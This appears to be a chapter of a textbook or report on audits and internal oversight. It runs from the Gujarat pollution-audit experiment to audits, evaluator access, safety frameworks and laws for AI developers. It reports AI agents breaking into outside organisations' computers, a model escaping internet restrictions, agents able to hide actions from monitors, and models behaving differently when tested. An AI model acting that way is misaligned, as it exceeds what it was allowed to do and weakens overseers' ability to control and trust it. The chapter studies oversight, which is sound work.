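*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tests what happens when someone other than the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. In 1996 the state's High Court had ordered highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year, because government inspections seemed to be failing. Private auditors visited each plant in three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

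Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But the plants hired the auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and randomly chose the other 233 for a new one, which changed four things:

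- *Appointment.* The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- *Fee.* A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- *Repeat checks.* Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
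- *Pay for accuracy.* In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system, where 29 per cent of audits had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, presumably because figures near zero would have attracted more attention. For particulates, such as soot and dust, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit when 59 per cent did, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent.

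A survey about six months after the last audits found that the new system had cut the plants' average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties.

### Which change did the work

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the new system got all of them. It can rule out that the new system just attracted more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and the same firms reported more truthfully under the new one. Duflo and colleagues also found signs that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself, but this evidence does not come from random assignment.

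They argue that the changes depend on one another. If only the fee rises, a plant can still pay the auditor on the side for a good report. Repeat checks have little effect on auditors who need the plant to rehire them, because a reputation for leniency is still valuable. An auditor assigned at random will still skip readings if the fee does not cover the cost of taking them.

The accuracy bonus alone was probably not enough to make auditors take the readings. Doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more, while the gap between the highest and lowest pay was only 17,500 rupees. Auditors must have had some other reason, such as professional pride or the fear of losing their place in the scheme. The experiment therefore does not show which change a legislator should choose if they can afford only one.

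Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries or countries. The most important limit is probably that pollution is easy to measure again. A second team can sample the same pipe ten days later, but there is no equivalent way to recheck last year's decision to keep a risky client. The regulator also punished plants often and could have their electricity cut off. More truthful reports would probably have changed little if nobody had acted on them. The study paid for the audits, so a permanent scheme would need a levy or public money. There were also 42 audit firms in the first year, enough to make random assignment worthwhile.

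### Four kinds of checker

An overseer can also choose a different kind of checker. Internal audit is a unit inside the organisation that is independent of the managers it examines and reports to the board on whether controls work. A monitor is an outsider whom a court or prosecutor imposes on a company after an offence, as American authorities did at Siemens.

| Checker | Access | Independence | Skill | Cost |
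|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Potentially everything, all year | Weak if executives control its pay and promotions, better if the board does | Knows the business, may lack specialists | Permanent salaries |
| Auditor hired by the firm | Whatever the contract allows | Weak if the firm can replace it | Can be high, but the firm may prefer leniency | A fee, which competition can push below the cost of proper work |
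| Court-appointed monitor | Broad, but for a fixed term | Strong, because managers cannot dismiss it | Depends on the person, who has to learn the business | High, and usually paid by the firm |
| Government inspector | Legal powers, but often short visits | No fee from the firm, though bribes or political pressure are possible | Often general, because industry pays specialists more | Public money, spread over many firms |

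Internal audit is well suited to the purchasing manager's kickbacks, but it is not enough against the sales managers' bribes. Checking for those requires someone the company cannot dismiss. The company cannot dismiss a monitor, but monitors arrive only after an offence and eventually leave. Inspectors can come earlier, but they may have many sites to cover. Gujarat's regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants.

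Access and skill are also wasted if nobody has to respond to the findings, as happened at TD Bank.

### Internal audit for AI developers

Outside organisations already test AI models for particular dangers. But in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that anyone checks whether developers' wider controls work or whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. They propose that internal auditors should do this, and describe four choices a developer would have to make.

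Auditors could examine the model, for instance whether its safeguards block harmful requests. They could examine the systems around it, such as the controls on who can use an unreleased model. Or they could examine governance, including who can stop a release and whether bad news reaches the board. Model audits deal most directly with the source of danger, but they need scarce experts, can delay releases, and go out of date quickly. Major models appear about every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss two or three. Governance audits are the cheapest and stay valid longest.

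An in-house team keeps secrets inside the company but may lack independence, while an outside firm is more likely to be independent but has to be given access to those secrets. Gomez and colleagues favour having a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists and gives them only the sensitive information they need.

Frequent audits stay relevant but take up the time of the people who build and test the models, so auditors can check different subjects on different schedules.

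A developer can show auditors its policies and organisation charts with little security risk, but these are weak evidence of how staff work day to day. Staff interviews, incident records, system logs and code are better evidence, but some of this material would be valuable to a thief. The developer can reduce that risk by having auditors read it in a closed room or for a limited time.

The proposal relies on auditing standards and earlier research, and has not been tested at an AI developer. Its comparison of costs also suggests a risk that a developer that wanted the least troublesome audit would choose a governance audit and limit it to charts and committee papers, which are the easiest to decouple from daily work. A better governance audit would examine the last few releases to find out who raised an objection and what happened next.

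Internal auditors also remain employees of the company they audit. Jonas Schuett, who had argued in 2024 for internal audit at AI developers, warned that genuine independence would be hard to preserve in fast-moving companies run by their founders.

### AI Assurance Levels

Two outside audits of the same developer can deserve very different amounts of trust. One team may have read a few documents that the company selected, while another examined the company's computers and questioned its staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference clear to readers of an audit.

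| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can conclude | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly what the company provides | Whether a particular system has certain properties, if the company's information is right | Best current practice, and the proposed minimum for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, with less reliance on the company's statements | How large the risks are across the company, with more confidence | Proposed near-term goal for the leading companies |
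| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | The same, with still more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to detect serious deception | That the company has not misled the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

Even a good AAL-2 audit could therefore miss a determined deception. An auditor who states the level at least tells the reader this.

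The proposal covers the whole organisation because a safe model can still cause harm if a thief copies it or managers ignore a warning about it. A developer can also cause harm with a model it never releases. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into the computers of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that a model may recognise that it is being tested. If it then behaves differently, the test is as unreliable as one that uses a planted payment the finance staff have spotted.

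Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They propose standard terms, which would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor, and a separate body to audit the auditors. They call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that carry out such assessments and would gain from more demand for them. This makes the body that audits the auditors more important, though it is no reason to reject the proposal.

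In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that there is yet much to audit. She points out that AI developers seldom make standard claims that an outsider could prove or disprove, and that nobody has a settled way of measuring whether a model might undermine human control. She therefore wants the evidence to be public, so that other researchers can judge it and develop standards. Her objection is strongest for predictions about what a model might do. An auditor can already check simpler claims, such as whether a company's monitoring covers all the agents it uses.

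### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that Anthropic kept to its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge in full. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same for his company.

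*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (Reuters) reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware, and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish.

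Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

An earlier METR project, which Anthropic says is separate from the pledge, gives some idea of how redaction works. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the project and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no fee, though Anthropic gave METR free access to its models. METR could state its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

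Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. Siemens had made a similar argument about its monitors' reports. The argument is stronger for Anthropic, because faster AI development may be dangerous, whereas nobody suffers if more companies learn to prevent bribery. But Anthropic also gains commercially from the redactions, so someone outside the company should decide which of them the danger justifies.

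METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This is some evidence against Gyges's claim that METR is not meaningfully independent. Gyges's best evidence is METR's own statement that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. He also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. The last objection is hard to answer, because an evaluator that takes no fee still needs access to do its work and may fear losing it.

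**OpenAI.** On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, whose terms the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length:

- Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey.
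- Transluce, a research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers.

None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first task in Amodei's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. The assessors also cannot read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that there are no standards yet for this work, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

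Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that the company had skipped a safety test, and no document proved it, OpenAI could keep the allegation out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then say that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement. This right should help readers recognise an incomplete report, though they still would not learn about the skipped test.

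Anthropic's arrangement with METR is much closer to the pledge than anything OpenAI has announced, and the access it provides looks closest to AAL-2. But both companies choose their own evaluators, and neither has adopted the random appointment or routine repeat checks from the Gujarat reform.

Deep access also creates a security risk, because the evaluator becomes another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

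### Terms for one audit

Suppose an AI developer uses agents for its own research. It states in its safety framework that software monitors every agent session and that staff review each serious alert within a day. Six auditors have 13 weeks to check both claims and will read 400 randomly chosen sessions. The following terms are partly based on Gujarat and on the agreements with METR and Apollo.

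| Term | What the contract says | Weak point it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | A public body draws the auditor at random from an accredited list. The developer can object only to a specific conflict of interest. | The developer picks a lenient auditor or drops a strict one |
| Fee | A pool funded by a levy on developers pays $700,000 whatever the findings, if the auditor passes an accuracy test. | The auditor softens the report to keep a client, or skips work |
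| Access | The auditors choose the sessions, see related messages and incident records, and interview any employee privately. They work on the developer's machines, and report any refusal. | The developer selects the evidence, or secrets leak |
| Reporting line | Executives have ten days to correct errors of fact, and the auditors record every change. The full report then goes to the board's outside directors and the public body, and the board must reply in writing within 30 days. | Executives bury the report, or the board ignores it |
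| Publication | The auditors publish their conclusions within 60 days. The developer can request redactions in categories fixed beforehand, and the public body settles disputes. | The developer hides bad news as a trade secret |

If a week of one person's work costs $8,000 (an invented figure), the audit costs $624,000, and the fee leaves $76,000 for overheads and profit. Without an accuracy test, auditors who read only half the sessions would save $312,000 and might never be caught.

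A second team could reread a fifth of the sessions, as in Gujarat, but serious problems may be rare. If the developer's monitors missed something in one session in a hundred, there is a 45 per cent chance that the 80 reread sessions include none of those, which would leave the second team with nothing important to compare.

The public body could instead hide 20 staged sessions among the 400 and pay the fee only if the auditors find at least 15. Auditors who read everything and recognise nine staged sessions in ten would fail about one audit in 90. Those who read only half would pass fewer than one audit in a hundred, so they would normally lose the $312,000 they had spent. The public body would also have to penalise false alarms, because auditors could otherwise find all 20 by flagging every session.

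The random draw is the hardest term to copy because few organisations can do this work. OpenAI's four assessors specialise in different problems, so for some audits the accredited list might contain only one auditor. In that case, the public body could appoint that auditor for a fixed period of several years, during which the developer could not dismiss it or reduce its access.

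## Assess the internal oversight of AI developers

Suppose an AI developer promises in its safety framework to test every new model for dangerous abilities before its own staff use it. The tests take three weeks, but the research teams want the model now because it writes better code than the last one. A manager lets them start using it, and the testers finish a month later. Even if no law requires the developer to keep its promise, this is organisational misconduct in Krawiec's sense, because employees broke the company's own rules for the company's benefit.

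### What a developer gains and loses

The five questions about Barings apply here too. Until something goes wrong, the developer is better off, because its research speeds up and it may release its next model sooner. Executives who own shares also gain. Stopping the early use would slow the developer down, and developers value time highly. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay, since the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

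The problem also extends beyond one company. In July 2026, the same month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). When two companies with different managers fail in similar ways, the cause is more likely to be shared commercial pressure or a shared technical problem than a few careless employees.

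A developer with weak oversight can lose customers and the trust of governments, which can also stop sales. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, the American government barred Anthropic in June 2026 from releasing its Mythos model to foreigners, citing national security, and lifted the ban about two and a half weeks later. But a strict developer can lose customers too. The Pentagon, for example, banned Anthropic over disagreements about AI safety.

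How much a developer wants oversight therefore depends on what the oversight protects. A developer's owners want good security for their own sake, because a thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, would take one of the developer's most valuable assets. The owners have less to lose if a model harms somebody else.

### Where developers differ from ordinary firms

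The worst harm from an AI model could exceed everything its developer owns. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* put Anthropic's market value at around $1.3 trillion in late November 2026, less than two weeks after its shares began trading. Suppose a company of that size can release a model now, with a one in a thousand chance of a disaster that costs other people $5 trillion. Waiting six weeks would remove the risk and cost the company $2 billion.

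The average harm is $5 billion, so society gains if the company waits. But the company cannot lose more than it has, so its average loss is only $1.3 billion, and owners who cared only about money would release the model. Raising the penalty for the disaster would not help, because the company would have nothing left to pay with. A fine for skipping the safety tests could help. If inspectors caught half of such cases, a fine above $1.4 billion would make waiting cheaper. These figures are invented, apart from the company's value, and they leave out any wish by managers to avoid causing a disaster, which may be strong. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he was working on AI's risks by 2016, long before he helped found Anthropic.

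Developers also write many of their own rules, so they can change a rule they fail to meet, whereas a bank cannot change the money-laundering law. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes how Elon Musk's xAI published a draft framework with specific limits on what its models could do. Grok 4 then exceeded the draft's limits for cyberattacks, and xAI left the limits out of the final version in August 2025. If the law also punishes developers for breaking their own promises, as California's now does, vague promises become safer for them.

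Outsiders usually cannot see how a developer uses its models internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that internal models often have more access to the company's systems and, because their users are employees, fewer safeguards. Some may be able to change code or start training runs. The fear of losing customers, on which Aviram relied, has much less effect here because customers and journalists don't see the faults of a model that only employees use. Kwon and Casper contrast this lack of outside scrutiny with American nuclear power stations, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it arrives. They also point out that internal decisions affect later products, because developers use these models to build the next ones.

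### What developers promise in writing

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria taken from industries with long experience of managing severe risks, such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scored zero for a criterion it did not mention and up to 100 per cent for a full and firm commitment. Saying it "may" do something earned less than saying it would.

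The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored 34 per cent, OpenAI 33, and the lowest company, Cohere, 8. A company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would have scored 54. The gap between usual and best practice was largest in governance, the part that covers who decides and who checks:

| Part of governance | Highest score | How the others did |
|---|---|---|
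| Rules for deciding whether to go ahead with a model | 75% (six companies) | Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% |
| A board committee for risk | 90% (OpenAI and Naver) | Nine scored 10% or less |
| Protection for staff who report concerns | 90% (Anthropic and G42) | Eight scored 10% or less |
| An executive in charge of risk | 75% (Anthropic) | Eight scored zero |
| Internal audit | 50% (Microsoft) | Seven scored zero |

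Most developers have written down how they will make decisions, but few have assigned anyone independent to check those decisions. Seven scored zero on internal audit: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere. A zero means only that the company's framework gives internal auditors no role. Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA are large listed companies that almost certainly have internal auditors for other purposes, and they could extend that work to AI risk. No company promised to refrain from interfering with outside evaluators' findings, so all twelve scored zero on that measure.

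Stelling and colleagues suggest that the shortage of good ways to measure AI risk is partly a scientific problem, since the methods may not exist yet. They think the governance gap may be a matter of choice, because banks and airlines have long had risk officers and internal auditors. That weakens the excuse that developers do not know what good oversight looks like, though a young company may still be building it.

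The scores also fit the idea that developers take most care to prevent losses they would bear themselves. The best scores were 74 per cent for measures against theft, 40 per cent for safeguards against misuse by customers and 30 per cent for measures against losing control of a model. But Stelling and colleagues say security scored higher than misuse safeguards because developers can borrow established methods from cybersecurity. Both explanations are plausible, and the scores are not enough to decide between them.

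The scores are based on what companies had written, and the raters acknowledge that a company may do better or much worse in practice. A developer far from the most dangerous capabilities can also make strict promises while giving up little. G42, an Emirati company, came third, and SaferAI had helped to write its framework. Anthropic's score is for a version of its framework that it replaced in February 2026.

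In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with risks from AI, published grades for nine developers that covered more than their frameworks. Seven researchers and governance experts judged six areas, including current harms and governance, using public information and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic came first with a C+, and no company received an A in any area, NDTV reports. Mistral, which came last, said that the method did not suit developers of open models, which users can download and modify. Four of the nine companies, including Mistral, had not answered the survey.

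### Whether companies kept their promises to the White House

Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. They promised, for example, to test their models for dangers, protect the models' weights, and give power to their trust and safety teams. The White House set up no way to check whether they kept these commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

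Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76 per cent of them. If they had awarded points at random at the study's average rate, they would have agreed on about half, which means many of the judgements were hard. The whole team then settled the disagreements.

The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to promote them. Only Google and Inflection documented that they had given a trust and safety team adequate resources or authority, for instance by requiring its assessments before a launch. OpenAI did not earn this point despite its high total. These scores fit Weaver, Treviño and Cochran's finding that outside pressure favours the parts of a programme that are easy to decouple from daily operations.

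The totals are less informative than they seem. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and pictures because they made no models that produce either. Eleven of the sixteen got no marks for protecting model weights, but a company might keep good security measures secret, and some of the sixteen develop few models of their own. The study is consistent with Burnat and Davidson's model of proxy compliance, as they say, but Wang and colleagues counted disclosures and did not measure harm. Their results would look similar if the companies had done good work and published little of it.

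### What employees report

Employees know more about a company's daily practice than people who only read its website. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies, published from 2019 to August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. "Responsible AI" here covers fairness, privacy and explaining a model's decisions as well as safety.

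They found that employees are more aware of the problems, that companies have made the work more routine, and that more teams use guidelines and software tools for it. But employees often still lack the training and organisational support to do the work well, and the tools seldom fit the product or the way a team works. This combination of more procedures and too little support is probably familiar to the scanner company's employees.

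The review cannot establish whether any of these procedures change a product. Researchers interviewed an average of 27 people in 106 of the studies, and they ran a controlled experiment in only two studies. Krawiec found a similar shortage of tests of compliance programmes in 2005. People who agree to an interview may also be keener on the subject than their colleagues. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had written studies that qualified for the review, so they know the field well but are not outsiders to it. They advise lawmakers to demand substantive accountability rather than correct procedure.

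### Promises that became weaker

Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of frameworks and found that some commitments had lost force:

| Developer | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Named the internal councils that could review decisions | Refers to an unnamed "governance function" |
| Google DeepMind | Gave doubling the earlier pace of AI progress as an example of a dangerous threshold | Mentions faster progress without a figure |
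| xAI | Would have outsiders test its safeguards | May show outsiders unredacted documents |
| Anthropic | Would pause training if its safeguards fell short | No longer promises to pause alone |

The Future of Life Institute reached a similar view in July 2026. Its evaluators said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts", according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The Korean article *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026) adds that all four had weakened or dropped the limits at which they would stop development, and that the institute feared this would push other companies to do the same.

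Anthropic's change, in February 2026, attracted the most attention because its earlier pledge had been unusually clear. Unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic published extensive reasons. Stelling and colleagues cite an argument for such flexibility, which is that rigid commitments can distort how a company assesses risk. The argument has some force, because if judging a model too dangerous automatically stops the company's main project, employees have a strong reason not to reach that judgment. This resembles Arlen's perverse effect, with the company's own rule in place of the fine.

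But the change also removed a commitment that outsiders could have held Anthropic to when stopping was expensive. That commitment was weaker than its reputation, because Anthropic had already reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, provided that it admitted the overall risk and pressed the government to act. A company could also reduce the distortion by giving the assessment to people whose pay and careers do not depend on the project.

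Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes one of the company's published safety goals: to build an automated method that finds ways around its filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. Anthropic set the goal in February with a deadline of January 2027, and reported completing it on 6 October. The goal has a clear measure and a comparison, which is more than most compliance programmes have. But Anthropic set and marked the test itself, and missing the goal would not have obliged it to stop anything.

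### The pauses of 2026

In September 2026 one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) dates the incident to 20 September, so the pause lasted less than two weeks. OpenAI said it had contained the incident and used the pause to strengthen its defences. It had AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found.

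Someone at OpenAI therefore noticed the problem, stopped valuable work and tested the repairs by attacking them, which is good evidence of some working oversight. However, METR and Redwood Research, which also evaluates AI safety, reported on 22 October that they had found several other weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

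OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, though it was slow to tell Australia about one case of unauthorised access. An organisation may not know to check its systems until it hears of such a case, but the developer may want to finish its own inquiry before it creates a record that others can use in court. A warning may also be late because the developer's monitoring missed the access at first, which would call for better detection rather than more candour.

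Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorised. OpenAI seems to have put a test result ahead of a launch date before any customer was harmed, which is what internal oversight is for. It also had a commercial reason to shelve the model, since few businesses want to buy one that exceeds its instructions.

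On 30 November, Amodei announced Anthropic's largest delay, which moved the start of training for its next major model from November to January. According to Scripps News, Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. A similar wait would have delayed the manager in the opening example by two weeks.

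Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. The company wanted to meet a higher standard first. Mathur reports that it was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, on top of the dozens already moved, and had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

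Amodei called such delays costly, and moving so many employees away from other work plainly costs money. Nolan (2026) nevertheless reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Investors may have thought that the delay made a much larger loss less likely, or that it would reassure customers. Other news also moves share prices, so one day's rise cannot establish either explanation. Some of the work also protects Anthropic's own property, including research methods it wants to keep from competitors. In the same essay, Amodei asked for laws that would impose similar limits on everyone, which would reduce what Anthropic loses by going slowly. The stated reasons may still be sincere, but these benefits make the delay weaker evidence that the company would put safety first at a serious loss.

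### Working oversight or fear of liability

OpenAI's September pause probably reflects both working controls and fear of liability. It followed a real incident, and the company had already been reviewing its models' activity since the Hugging Face attack in July. The organisations it had to notify might sue or complain to regulators, which gave it legal reasons to stop, but it also needed working controls to know that there was something to stop. The law uses penalties to make companies supervise themselves, so fear of liability is not in itself a defect. It becomes a problem if a company supervises only what outsiders are likely to discover.

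The shelved release is better evidence of oversight, because the reported reason was a test that outsiders had not seen. Anthropic's November delay is harder to classify. If Amodei's account is right, neither an incident nor a threatened lawsuit forced it. But the chief executive announced the delay and kept the decision to extend it, and since February the company has had no promise to pause that others could invoke. The delay is therefore evidence of what Anthropic's leaders wanted in November. It did not test whether internal oversight works when they want to go faster, as it must.

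A director or regulator could learn more from a company's internal records than from its announcements:

| What to check | Suggests working oversight | Suggests fear of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Who first proposed stopping | Testers or monitoring staff, under a rule that already existed | Lawyers or executives, after outsiders had learned of the problem |
| When the company set its conditions for restarting | At the start of the pause, in writing | Near the end, or never |
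| What it did about near misses that only insiders knew of | Slowed down for some of them too | Carried on |
| Who confirmed the repairs | Someone the project's managers could not overrule | Nobody outside the project |

METR's evaluators at Anthropic may have enough access to check some of this. OpenAI's outside assessors cannot read internal messages, so they would struggle to find out who first proposed a pause.

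## Write rules for AI developers' internal oversight

An outsider can read a developer's internal records only if a law or a contract gives them the right. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have started to write such laws. A law can require a developer to publish a document, follow a procedure, achieve a tested result or report harm. A company with a cosmetic programme can easily publish a document, but it will struggle to achieve a good test result if someone else designs and runs the test.

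### What the current laws require

The three state laws apply to nearly the same companies, according to a comparison that METR updated in July 2026. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The harm they address is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or damage above $1 billion, from a single incident. The European computing threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, though officials can exempt a model above it or include one below it.

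| Law | Document | Procedure | Tested result | Report of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | Follow the framework | None | Within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, with a more detailed framework | Follow the framework | None | Within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same as California, with the framework due from 2028 | Follow the framework, with a yearly outside audit from 2028 | None | Within 72 hours |
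| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Framework and model reports, sent to the European AI Office | Follow the framework, use outside evaluators, and give risk staff adequate resources | Justify the remaining risk | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

None of the state laws specifies a test that a model must pass. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a large developer to describe how it approaches ten topics, such as dangerous capabilities and the theft of model weights, and then to comply with its own description. The state can therefore punish a developer for skipping a test it promised to run, but has little to enforce if the developer promised only to consider testing.

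The European Code of Practice sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it. Companies that have not, such as Meta, must show that they comply by other adequate means. Signatories should bring in outside evaluators for each new frontier model, unless it is at least as safe as a comparable one. They should also do so every six months for their most capable models. Before selling a model in the EU, they must explain to the AI Office why its risks are acceptable. This comes closest to requiring a tested result, but each developer defines acceptable risk in its own framework.

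The companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

California's act took effect on 1 January 2026 and carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Illinois's act sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). In California, New York and Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the duties on developers, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The New York and Illinois acts take effect on 1 January 2027, so neither state can enforce its act yet. The European duties have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has had the power to enforce them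 since August 2026. Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This difference in penalties could affect what developers do. In the earlier example of a company that could save $2 billion by skipping a six-week wait, only a fine above $1.4 billion made waiting cheaper. A European fine could reach that amount for a company with turnover above about $47 billion, but an American state would have to prove hundreds of separate violations to reach it. A lawsuit could hurt a developer more than the fine, because it would expose internal documents and alarm customers.

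### Illinois's outside audit

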